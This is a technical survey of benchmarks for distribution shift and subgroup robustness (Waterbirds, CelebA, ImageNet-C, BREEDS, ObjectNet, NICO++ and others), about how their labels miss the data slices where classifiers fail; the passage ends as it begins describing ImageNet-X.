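# Benchmarks for distribution shift and subgroup robustness, and their missing labels for the slices where models fail

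## What is a failing slice, and what kinds of label do benchmarks carry?

A robustness benchmark is a set of test data with a fixed scoring method. Researchers use it to check whether a machine-learning model stays accurate when the data change or when they score it on one kind of input at a time. Most models in this literature are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign a new input (a photograph, an X-ray, a comment on a website) to one of several classes. Developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the share of those examples that the classifier gets right. This accuracy is an average over data from the same source as the training set. It does not measure how the model performs on data from elsewhere, and it can be high even when the model fails on a whole kind of input.

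### Distribution shift and spurious correlation

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two common forms in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications. In domain generalization, the model is tested on data from new domains, which are sources of data such as hospitals or cameras. A typical case is a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then used at another. In subpopulation shift, the same groups of inputs occur in training and in later use, but in different proportions. In *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) mention a rural clinic and a general hospital that both see old and young patients, but in different proportions.

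Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains, and both forms of shift as changes in the domains' shares. In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in training, and researchers usually report the average error on these new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, and researchers usually report the result for the domain where the model does worst. For example, one model that classifies land use from satellite images has an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its score is 32.8%.

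A spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and its class that holds in the training data but not in general. Cheng and colleagues describe photographs in which cows stand on grass and camels in the desert. A model can score well on these photographs by relying on the ground, but it may then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Cows on sand are also rare in the training set, so moving to a place where they are common is a subpopulation shift as well. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets and found that existing algorithms help subgroups only under some types of shift.

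### How an average can conceal a failure

A slice is a set of examples that share a property a person can name. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, give the example of photographs of vintage vehicles for a program that detects cars. A failing slice is one on which a particular trained model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. Some papers call it an "error slice" or a "blindspot".

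Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, and 50 of them form a slice. The model gets 20 of those 50 right and 930 of the other 950, so its overall accuracy is 95% while its accuracy on the slice is 40%. The slice is so small that even an extreme result there barely changes overall accuracy, which would be 93% if the model got every image in the slice wrong and 98% if it got them all right. A subpopulation shift can expose the failure. If the slice made up half of all images and nothing else changed, the same model's accuracy would drop to about 69%.

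The effect is easy to reproduce with real photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties in celebrity portraits, selected so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together. The model was right 99.1% of the time for people without neckties, but only 51.9% of the time for those among them who wore eyeglasses. This group is a planted slice because the researchers caused the failure on purpose, whereas a natural slice arises without anyone planning it.

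Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call the presence of unrecognized subsets within a class "hidden stratification". In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, they warn that scores on held-out data may be falsely reassuring because the larger subsets dominate them. They add that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so the small slice may well be the one that matters most to patients.

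### Four kinds of label on one chest X-ray

Whether anyone notices such a failure depends a good deal on what the dataset records about each example. Suppose hospital A X-rays a woman with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) before doctors insert a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. The image could carry four kinds of label.

| Kind of label | What it marks | On this X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Class label | the answer the model should give | collapsed lung |
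| Domain label | where the example came from | hospital A |
| Attribute | an annotated property other than the class | female patient |
| Slice label | whether the example belongs to a given failing slice | yes, for a model that fails on collapsed lungs without a drain |

A group is the set of examples that share one combination of class and attribute, such as women with a collapsed lung. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the labelled group where the model does worst. Domains and attributes can overlap. In one WILDS dataset of online comments, for instance, Koh and colleagues use demographic groups as the domains.

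Real datasets usually carry some of these labels and lack others. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, comes with findings, patient number, age, sex and view position (Kale and Bajwa, 2026, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*). These labels are enough to compute a model's accuracy for women or for patients over 60, but not for X-rays without a chest drain, which someone would have to identify by looking at the images again. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a model that did much worse on those cases. Splitting the data by recorded categories is the standard way to look for systematic failures in medical imaging, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), but it misses failures that depend on unrecorded properties.

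### "Failing" describes a model on the data

Class, domain and attribute labels describe the data, so their correctness doesn't depend on which model is tested. A failing-slice label also describes how a particular model performs on that data. For example, a radiologist could record the absence of a drain in an image as an attribute, but images without a drain can be labelled a failing slice only once someone has shown that a particular model does badly on them.

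Kale and Bajwa put yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. On the same 432 images with a collapsed lung, two models (HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL) detected none, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are both medical adaptations of Qwen2.5-VL, so models with the same starting point can fail differently. HuatuoGPT-Vision does not simply answer "no" to everything, since it detected 64% of infiltrations, another finding in the same dataset. The failure on collapsed lungs covers a whole finding, which the class labels already mark, so counting results separately for each finding was enough to expose it. A slice inside a class is harder to find because no column in the data separates it from the rest of the class.

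Much smaller differences between models can matter too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that training runs identical except for the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, can produce models that rely on different shortcuts. These models may score equally well on held-out data and still behave very differently in use. A slice label that is correct for one model may therefore not be correct for its retrained successor. Because slice labels depend on the model as well as the dataset, benchmark makers can't publish them once for all users, as they can with domain labels.

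### The formal condition

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the condition as an inequality. A model fails on a slice if

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside the slice − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a margin that depends on the application. For accuracy they set it at 10 percentage points. In the example with 1,000 images, accuracy outside the slice is 97.9%, and 40 is far below 97.9 − 10, so the slice fails.

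Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, instead compare the slice with the whole dataset, including the slice itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual definition in the same form. Including the slice shrinks the gap in proportion to the slice's share of the data, from 57.9 points to 55 in the example. The difference is trivial for a small slice, but the gap halves for a slice that makes up half the data, which may then count as failing under one definition and not the other.

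Whether a slice counts as failing also depends on the measure. In Kale and Bajwa's audit, MedGemma detected 95% of the cases of atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue), but it also reported the condition in about 68% of the X-rays without it. A researcher who scores only the positive cases will miss these false positives.

The inequality doesn't set the size of the margin. On a slice of ten images, one extra mistake raises the error rate by ten points, which is Eyuboglu and colleagues' entire margin, so a small slice can count as failing by chance. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed thresholds partly because error rates vary so much between patterns and partly because a high error rate in a subset may come from a noisy grouping of the examples.

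A more basic problem is that the inequality is too easy to satisfy. In the running example, the model gets 50 images wrong, 30 in the slice and 20 elsewhere. A set of exactly those 50 images has zero accuracy inside it and 100% outside it, but it is only a list of mistakes. Definitions of a failing slice therefore also require coherence, the degree to which the members share one nameable property. Coherence is much harder to define precisely than accuracy. *HiBug2* (2025) states that error slices have no ground truth, since different people may define and label the attributes of the same images in very different ways.

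### How slice-discovery methods search

A slice-discovery method takes a trained model and labelled data and returns sets of examples as proposed failing slices. It needs ordinary class labels to identify the model's errors. The data should be examples the model was not trained on because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a deep network often fits its training set almost perfectly. Its few mistakes there are of little use for predicting how it will do on new data.

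The usual method has two steps. First, the researcher turns every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, so that similar inputs lie close together. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), for example, took 512 numbers for each photograph of a face from the last hidden layer of the classifier under test. Second, an algorithm clusters the embeddings to find regions where examples lie close together and the model is wrong unusually often. A person can then inspect the examples from each region and try to name what they have in common.

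The recipe is meant to find slices that are coherent and have low accuracy. It identifies low accuracy from the model's recorded errors. For coherence, it assumes that examples close together in the embedding also share something a person would recognize, but this is not always true. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tried their own method on a car detector, it returned sensible slices such as car interiors and police vehicles, but also one whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

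Three methods recur in this literature. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), clusters each class separately in the model's own embedding, uses the clusters in place of missing subclass labels, and trains a new model to do well on the cluster where performance is worst. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches the model's last layer for one compact region with high average error, then discounts that region and searches again. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds images and text in one space so that it can describe each group of errors in words.

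*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) still clusters a model's errors, but by the model's scores for concepts that people can understand, such as "dark skin". The main alternative to clustering, which Zhang and colleagues call "tag-then-slice", generates descriptive tags for the images, then searches for combinations of tags associated with many errors. The results are easier to read, but the search can only find failures that a combination of tags can describe.

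Two methods can return quite different sets for the same model. On a classifier that predicts the perceived gender of a face, d'Eon and colleagues compared Spotlight with GEORGE. Spotlight gathered profile views in one set, mostly young children in another and shadowed or obscured faces in a third. GEORGE's worst clusters mixed camera angles, lighting and obstructions. The comparison favours Spotlight, but Spotlight's inventors made it, largely by eye and without a list of the slices on which the classifier fails.

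Researchers could evaluate slice-discovery methods better if they had slice labels to check against. They could compute precision-at-10, for instance, which is the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a proposed slice that belong to the known slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues observe that most public datasets have no such labels. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) add in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that researchers who know some of a model's failing slices usually do not know all of them. A proposed slice that matches no labelled slice may therefore be a false alarm or a natural slice that nobody has noticed yet. People build slice-discovery methods because failing slices are unlabelled, but the missing labels also make it hard to tell which methods find those slices.

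## What do Waterbirds, CelebA and similar datasets annotate?

Waterbirds, CelebA and the datasets modelled on them annotate a shortcut that researchers already suspect. Each image usually has one annotated attribute that is spuriously correlated with its class. Researchers rank training methods by worst-group accuracy.

### The four groups in each dataset

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made Waterbirds in 2020 by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The birds come from CUB, a set of bird photographs, and the backgrounds from Places, a set of scene photographs (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

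CelebA contains celebrity portraits annotated for 40 attributes, including eyeglasses, neckties and blond hair. For robustness tests, researchers use blond hair as the class and the person's sex as the shortcut, and ignore the other 38 attributes. The two are naturally correlated, with men making up only 6% of the blond people in the training set. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists the size of every group.

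| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | not blond, male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
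| CelebA | blond, male | 1,387 | 180 |

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all training examples. Jo and colleagues report that ERM reaches 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 62.6% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures are 94.9% and 47.7%, the second slightly worse than random guessing. The averages stay high because Jo and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data.

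Jo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, but *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 74.9% among the published results it collects. A new method's apparent gain over ordinary training therefore depends partly on which reported baseline is used.

### Two shortcuts at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of images with more than one shortcut, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and each image has two annotated shortcuts, the background and an extra object beside the car. Each shortcut can be urban or rural, which makes eight groups instead of the four that a single shortcut would give. They found that methods that made a model rely less on one shortcut often made it rely more on the other.

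A dataset with a single annotated attribute can't reveal this problem. If a method stops a model from relying on the background in Waterbirds and the model relies on an unlabelled cue instead, the worst-group score may still go up.

### Where methods use the group labels

Some methods use group labels openly. The standard example is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which changes the quantity that training minimizes:

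- Ordinary training: min over θ of the average loss over all examples
- Group DRO: min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss within g ]

Group DRO keeps a weight for every group. It multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's loss on that group, then rescales all weights to sum to one. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Examples from groups with large weights change the model more. On CelebA, the algorithm requires a group label for each of the 162,770 training images.

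Many later methods train without group labels but usually still need them in the validation set, the data held out for choosing a method's settings, even though their inventors often say that they need no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains a model, gives extra weight to the images it got wrong and trains again, without using group labels in either round. But researchers normally choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and measuring that requires a group label for every image in the set. Luo and colleagues quote a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% for JTT with these validation labels and 40.6% without them, which is below their own figure of 44.6% for ordinary training.

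Wang and colleagues sort published results by how each method uses group labels. The table gives some of their worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| XRM + Group DRO | no | none | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| JTT | no | to choose the model | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | no | to fit and choose the model | 92.9% | 88.3% |
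| ProME | no | to fit and choose the model | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | yes | to choose the model | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Only the ProME figures come from Wang and colleagues' own runs. They took the others from papers with differing protocols, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, the result for XRM, which infers the groups, suggests that a method can come close to the best scores without using group labels before scoring, which always requires them.

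Deep feature reweighting (DFR) makes more use of the validation set than JTT does. It keeps a trained network and refits the last layer on validation images, balanced so that every group counts equally. ProME ends with the same step. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, four variants of their training procedure had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before the refit, and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. Refitting the last layer with group labels removed most of the differences between the variants.

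The size of the Waterbirds validation set helps explain this, since it contains 133 waterbirds on land and the training set contains only 56. When Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on group-balanced training images instead of validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% rather than 92.5%. On CelebA, which has 1,387 blond men in its training set, worst-group accuracy fell by less than two points. So a method that trains on Waterbirds "without group labels" can still learn from the validation set, which contains 70% of the labelled waterbirds on land outside the test set.

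Papers don't consistently count fitting on validation group labels as using group labels. Jo and colleagues mark SSA, a method that infers the groups of training images, as using no group labels. But Wang and colleagues list it with DFR among the methods that fit on labelled validation groups.

### Choosing a model without attribute labels

SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how much performance drops when attribute labels are missing from the validation set as well as the training set. They trained over 10,000 models to test 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best and repeated the training with three random seeds. The project's website now lists 13 datasets.

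Without attribute labels, the only groups are the classes, so the closest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training, and compared the result with an "oracle" that chooses the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the test set. Over six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the oracle's when they chose by worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when they chose by overall accuracy.

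This result is useful for anyone without attribute labels, but it is less reassuring for CelebA, where the loss was 5.0 points, the largest of the six. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in CelebA's validation set are men, so a model can fail on most blond men and still do well on the blond class as a whole. Yang and colleagues still needed attribute labels on the test images to find out that the substitute works.

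In the same benchmark, retraining the classifier layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and by 11.9 points on those dominated by unequal class sizes. It did not improve worst-group accuracy where the main problem was a rare attribute, and lowered it by 0.4 points where the test set contained attributes absent from training.

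Worst-group accuracy measures the share of a group's images that the model classifies correctly, but not how many other images it wrongly puts in the same class. Yang and colleagues found that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. They consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, where a model that finds more of the sick patients in a rare group may also diagnose more healthy people as sick.

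### How finely the scores can separate methods

The best methods on CelebA are now within a point or two of each other, and the test set is too small to separate them. It has only 180 images of blond men, so each image changes accuracy on that group by more than half a point. If a model gets 89% of them right, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 2.3 points. Methods tested on the same images share some of this error, but a one-point gap is still weak evidence that one method is better. Averaging over random seeds doesn't help much, because every seed is tested on the same 180 images. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of about one point at 93% accuracy.

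Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt about Waterbirds in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. They removed the background from every image, leaving only the bird, then trained and tested a model in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. Several methods score higher with the backgrounds in place, including DFR at 89.7% in the same comparison, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these methods have overfitted the benchmark.

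That may be so, but 85.6% is not a strict ceiling. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images even when the backgrounds are removed, so ordinary training can still favour them. A method that balances the groups also corrects for this imbalance, so it could legitimately beat a model trained on the birds alone.

Liu and colleagues also tested the same methods on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background, so two of the four groups have no training examples. Group DRO dropped from 87.2% to 56.5% and DFR from 89.7% to 48.2%. Their own method, which uses a vision-language model to direct the classifier's attention to the bird, reached 79.7%. Group labels help a model with a rare group only if the training set contains examples of that group.

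### Variation inside a labelled group

Group DRO prepares a model for changes in the size of the groups. It assumes that the images within each group will stay the same kind of images. In symbols, the later data are a mixture

Σ β_g P_g

where P_g is the distribution of images in group g and β_g its share. The shares may change freely, but each P_g stays as it was in training. For a group with 56 training images this is a strong assumption, since so few examples will hardly cover all the ways in which a waterbird can appear on land.

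Jo and colleagues tested the effect of changing which members of the smallest group appear in training and which in testing. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set wore them. Every image kept its group label. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard and shifted versions.

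| Method | Waterbirds | Shifted Waterbirds | CelebA | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE, which starts training on a small group-balanced set and gradually expands it, has the best score on standard CelebA but loses 34.7 points in the shifted version. Its shifted score varies by ±11.2 points over three seeds, but every method in the table loses at least 18 points. The comparison doesn't show whether glasses make hair colour harder to judge in any portrait or the models fail because they saw no blond men with glasses in training. Either way, the label "blond, male" is too coarse to reveal the failure, and a standard worst-group score of 91% doesn't reveal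 it either.

Jo and colleagues' remedy is to let each P_g move as well. Their method trains on the worst distribution within a distance ε_g of the observed one, with

ε_g = ε / √n_g

where n_g is the number of training images in the group and ε a setting that the researcher chooses. Waterbirds on land get a radius about eight times that of landbirds on land, because the group is about 62 times smaller. In practice the algorithm takes the embedding of each image, shifts it by up to ε_g in the direction that increases the model's loss, and trains on the result. This softens the drop on shifted CelebA but does not prevent it.

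The experiment was possible because the source data have finer labels than the benchmarks use. CUB identifies each bird's species, and CelebA's 40 attributes include eyeglasses. Nobody can run the same test on an unannotated property, such as the lighting in a portrait. Jo and colleagues similarly expect such labels to be hard to obtain for text.

To avoid needing finer labels, Luo and colleagues clustered the training images by embedding, generated synthetic images for each cluster, and refitted a model's last layer on a set that balanced the clusters instead of the labelled groups. On CelebA this gave a worst-group accuracy of up to 82.6%, against 62.8% with a balanced set of real validation images. They attribute the gain partly to the finer balance, but also note that they fitted the real set only once, without the repeated sampling that normally stabilises deep feature reweighting (DFR).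 Published DFR results on CelebA are around 88%, so the comparison overstates the benefit of the clusters. On Waterbirds, the real images did slightly better.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

In the table, both Group DRO and the method of Jo and colleagues score higher on shifted Waterbirds than on the standard version, although the shift should make the task harder. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds, an error that Asgari and colleagues had reported in 2022. A model that classifies these species correctly gets a lower score.

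With the labels corrected, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the unshifted dataset rises from 90.6% to 94.1%, and the shifted version is again the harder one. On the standard dataset, all five methods in the table are within 1.6 points of each other, so label errors that change accuracy by 3.5 points could easily affect which method ranks first.

The label errors would also mislead a search for failing slices. They affect whole species, so the affected images share a property that a person can name, and a good model will disagree with the labels on many of them. Such a species meets the definition of a failing slice even though the labels are wrong, not the model.

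### Whether the benchmarks agree

If these datasets all measure resistance to spurious correlations, they should rank training methods in a similar order. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this using scores published by Yang and colleagues. Results on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with those on CelebA and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six annotated contexts. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

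The disagreement is real but not very stable. In Yang and colleagues' main table, which covers models trained and chosen without attribute labels, DFR has the highest score on both datasets. Noise may also contribute on NICO++, where several methods score exactly 33.3% with every random seed, which suggests that a handful of images determine the worst-group score. Bell and colleagues rule out that the scores on either dataset are too close together to rank, since the spread is about six points on both.

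They then propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a model from ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark must agree with others that pose a similar problem, and disagree with those that do not.

The last requirement needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious correlation adds to the task. They train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives small groups more weight, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

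K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model) ]

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. A benchmark has convergent validity if its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. The table gives their results for five datasets. Spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. Higher values in the last column are better.

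| Dataset | K | Spread over groups | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, meets none of the requirements. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, fails only on convergent validity. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants that has no usable shortcut, and it also fails only on convergent validity. They treat the remaining benchmarks as valid, including Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, NICO++, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and CivilComments (online comments).

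Some of these verdicts are more certain than others. The case against ImageNetBG is clear, since its groups hardly differ in accuracy. The verdict on MultiNLI is less certain, because Bell and colleagues warn that K is not comparable between image models and text models, and most of the other benchmarks consist of images. Part of Waterbirds' high score may come from Citybirds, a copy with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues made and included among the benchmarks. MetaShift passes with less than half the convergent validity of Waterbirds, but they state no threshold for passing.

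Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. On six of eight datasets, this method beat the one with the best average over all benchmarks. The gain was 0.6 points on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world. They also argue against using CelebA for benchmarking at all, because its task ties hair colour to a binary gender that an outside annotator assigned.

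All three of their tests, as implemented, depend on group labels, and K becomes less reliable as errors in the attribute labels increase. A benchmark can therefore pass all three and still miss a failure within a single group, such as the one on blond men with glasses.

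## What do the object-recognition robustness tests annotate?

Object-recognition tests cover many more classes than Waterbirds and CelebA, and some record a dozen or more properties of each image. Most build on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a validation set of 50,000. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* lists several variants that record only the class, including ImageNet-V2, which contains photographs collected later for the same classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches. Testing a model on either gives its accuracy for each class and overall, but does not show what the difficult images have in common.

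### Corruptions added to an image

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, made by running 15 algorithms over ImageNet's validation images. The algorithms add noise, blur, weather such as fog or snow, or digital damage such as JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. The program that corrupts an image also determines the labels for its corruption type and severity, so no annotator is needed.

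Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (model's error rates, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed over five severities)

The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with 89 on glass blur and 57 on brightness. It made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on intact images, so its advantage over AlexNet was much smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative score that subtracts each network's error on intact images. On this measure, robustness seemed to have declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

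ImageNet-C identifies the cause of a failure unusually well. Every corrupted image has an intact original, so if a model recognizes the original but not the corrupted copy, the corruption caused the failure. But the labels cover only the corruption the algorithm added. If a model fails to recognize a dog because the dog is lying on its back, no label in ImageNet-C records the pose.

The dataset is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, applies it to CLIP, which embeds images and text in one space. *SwordBench* omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, so an error there may not be the model's fault.

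### Subclasses kept out of training

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) obtained subclass labels without annotating any images. It grouped ImageNet's classes into superclasses and used the original labels as subclass labels. For each superclass, it randomly assigned some subclasses to training and others to testing. For example, a model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians.

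The grouping took some manual work. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, which puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues removed such groupings because their members look nothing alike. They then made four tasks, which use between 68 and 260 ImageNet classes:

| Task | Superclasses | Subclasses in each |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 |
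| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 |

The test subclasses never appear in training, so the change, although described as a subpopulation shift, is closer to what Koh and colleagues call domain generalization.

The score is accuracy at naming the superclass of images from the held-out subclasses. In 2020, most standard networks lost more than 30% of accuracy on these images, while crowd workers lost little. But the workers chose between only two superclasses at a time, while the networks chose among 13 to 30, so the two drops are not directly comparable. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) still included Living-17 and Entity-30 among its test sets.

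A researcher can use these labels to find that a model fails on Dalmatians, but the labels don't help identify failures that span ImageNet's classes, such as failures on objects in deep shadow.

### Objects posed on instruction

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph household objects at home. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 object rotations to use. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs they received. The images cover 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and the licence forbids training on the images.

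The rotation labels record the pose the app requested, which could differ from the actual pose. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are hard to balance in unusual positions. It is also unclear which labels are public. Barbu and colleagues write that every image has all three labels and that "additional per-image annotations" are on the project's website, but they don't list those annotations. Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, which offers a re-encoded copy, mentions the added ImageNet labels but no fields for rotation, viewpoint or background.

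Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40–45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. These figures, too, are dated. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes Barbu and colleagues for giving cluttered scenes to networks built to recognize a single object. Testing on the isolated object instead improves performance by 20–30%, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022). Clutter therefore probably caused part of the drop, and ObjectNet's three factors do not cover it.

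Barbu and colleagues also report how much each factor matters for ResNet-152, one of the six networks. The accuracy gap between the best and worst setting was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the settings within each class before averaging over classes. This produces a gap even if a factor has no effect, because some background will come first in each class by chance. With about 40 images for each combination of class and background and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 10 to 15 points. Averaging each background's accuracy over all classes before ranking the backgrounds would avoid this problem.

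Some newer tests record the angle itself. *MOO* (2026) labels computer-rendered images of cattle with the exact horizontal and vertical angles of the camera, to test whether a model can recognize the same animal from another side. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) introduces OR-Bench, which uses 2,109 questions about 73 objects to test whether vision-language models can judge how far an object has turned between two or more images. When a question asks the model to choose among images, they all show the same object, so the model can't answer by recognizing the object. Both tests can reveal failures at particular angles, but neither tests ordinary object recognition.

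### The context of natural photographs

*MetaShift* (2022) sorts existing photographs by context. It groups images from Visual Genome, whose annotations list each image's contents, into 12,868 sets across 410 classes, or about 31 per class. One set might hold cats in bathrooms and another cats with cars. Each set has an explanation of what distinguishes it, and a distance score measures how much any two sets differ. A researcher can train on some contexts, test on others and check whether accuracy falls as the distance grows.

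*NICO++* (2022) uses fewer contexts but applies the same ones to every class. The ten common contexts are water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark, and each class also has some unique ones. The version in Yang and colleagues' benchmark uses six. Researchers measure either accuracy in contexts absent from training or worst-group accuracy. A 2022 competition on the dataset provided context labels for training in the track that used only common contexts, but not in the track that included unique ones, according to *SimpleDG* (2022).

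Some combinations of class and context are rare. NICO++ has 313 photographs of monitors indoors but only 50 in each of seven other contexts. Even if a researcher used all 50 for testing, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of almost six percentage points. This sampling error may explain some of the disagreement with Waterbirds noted earlier.

The ten contexts also overlap. A photograph can show a penguin on a rock, outdoors, in winter and in dim light, but judging by the image counts, each photograph is probably filed under only one context. If a model fails on penguins in winter, readers can't tell from the label whether the snow or the dim light caused the failure.

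### How ImageNet-X labels natural variation

*ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) annotates all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images with 16 factors. Of the tests in this section, it comes closest to explaining errors on ordinary photographs.

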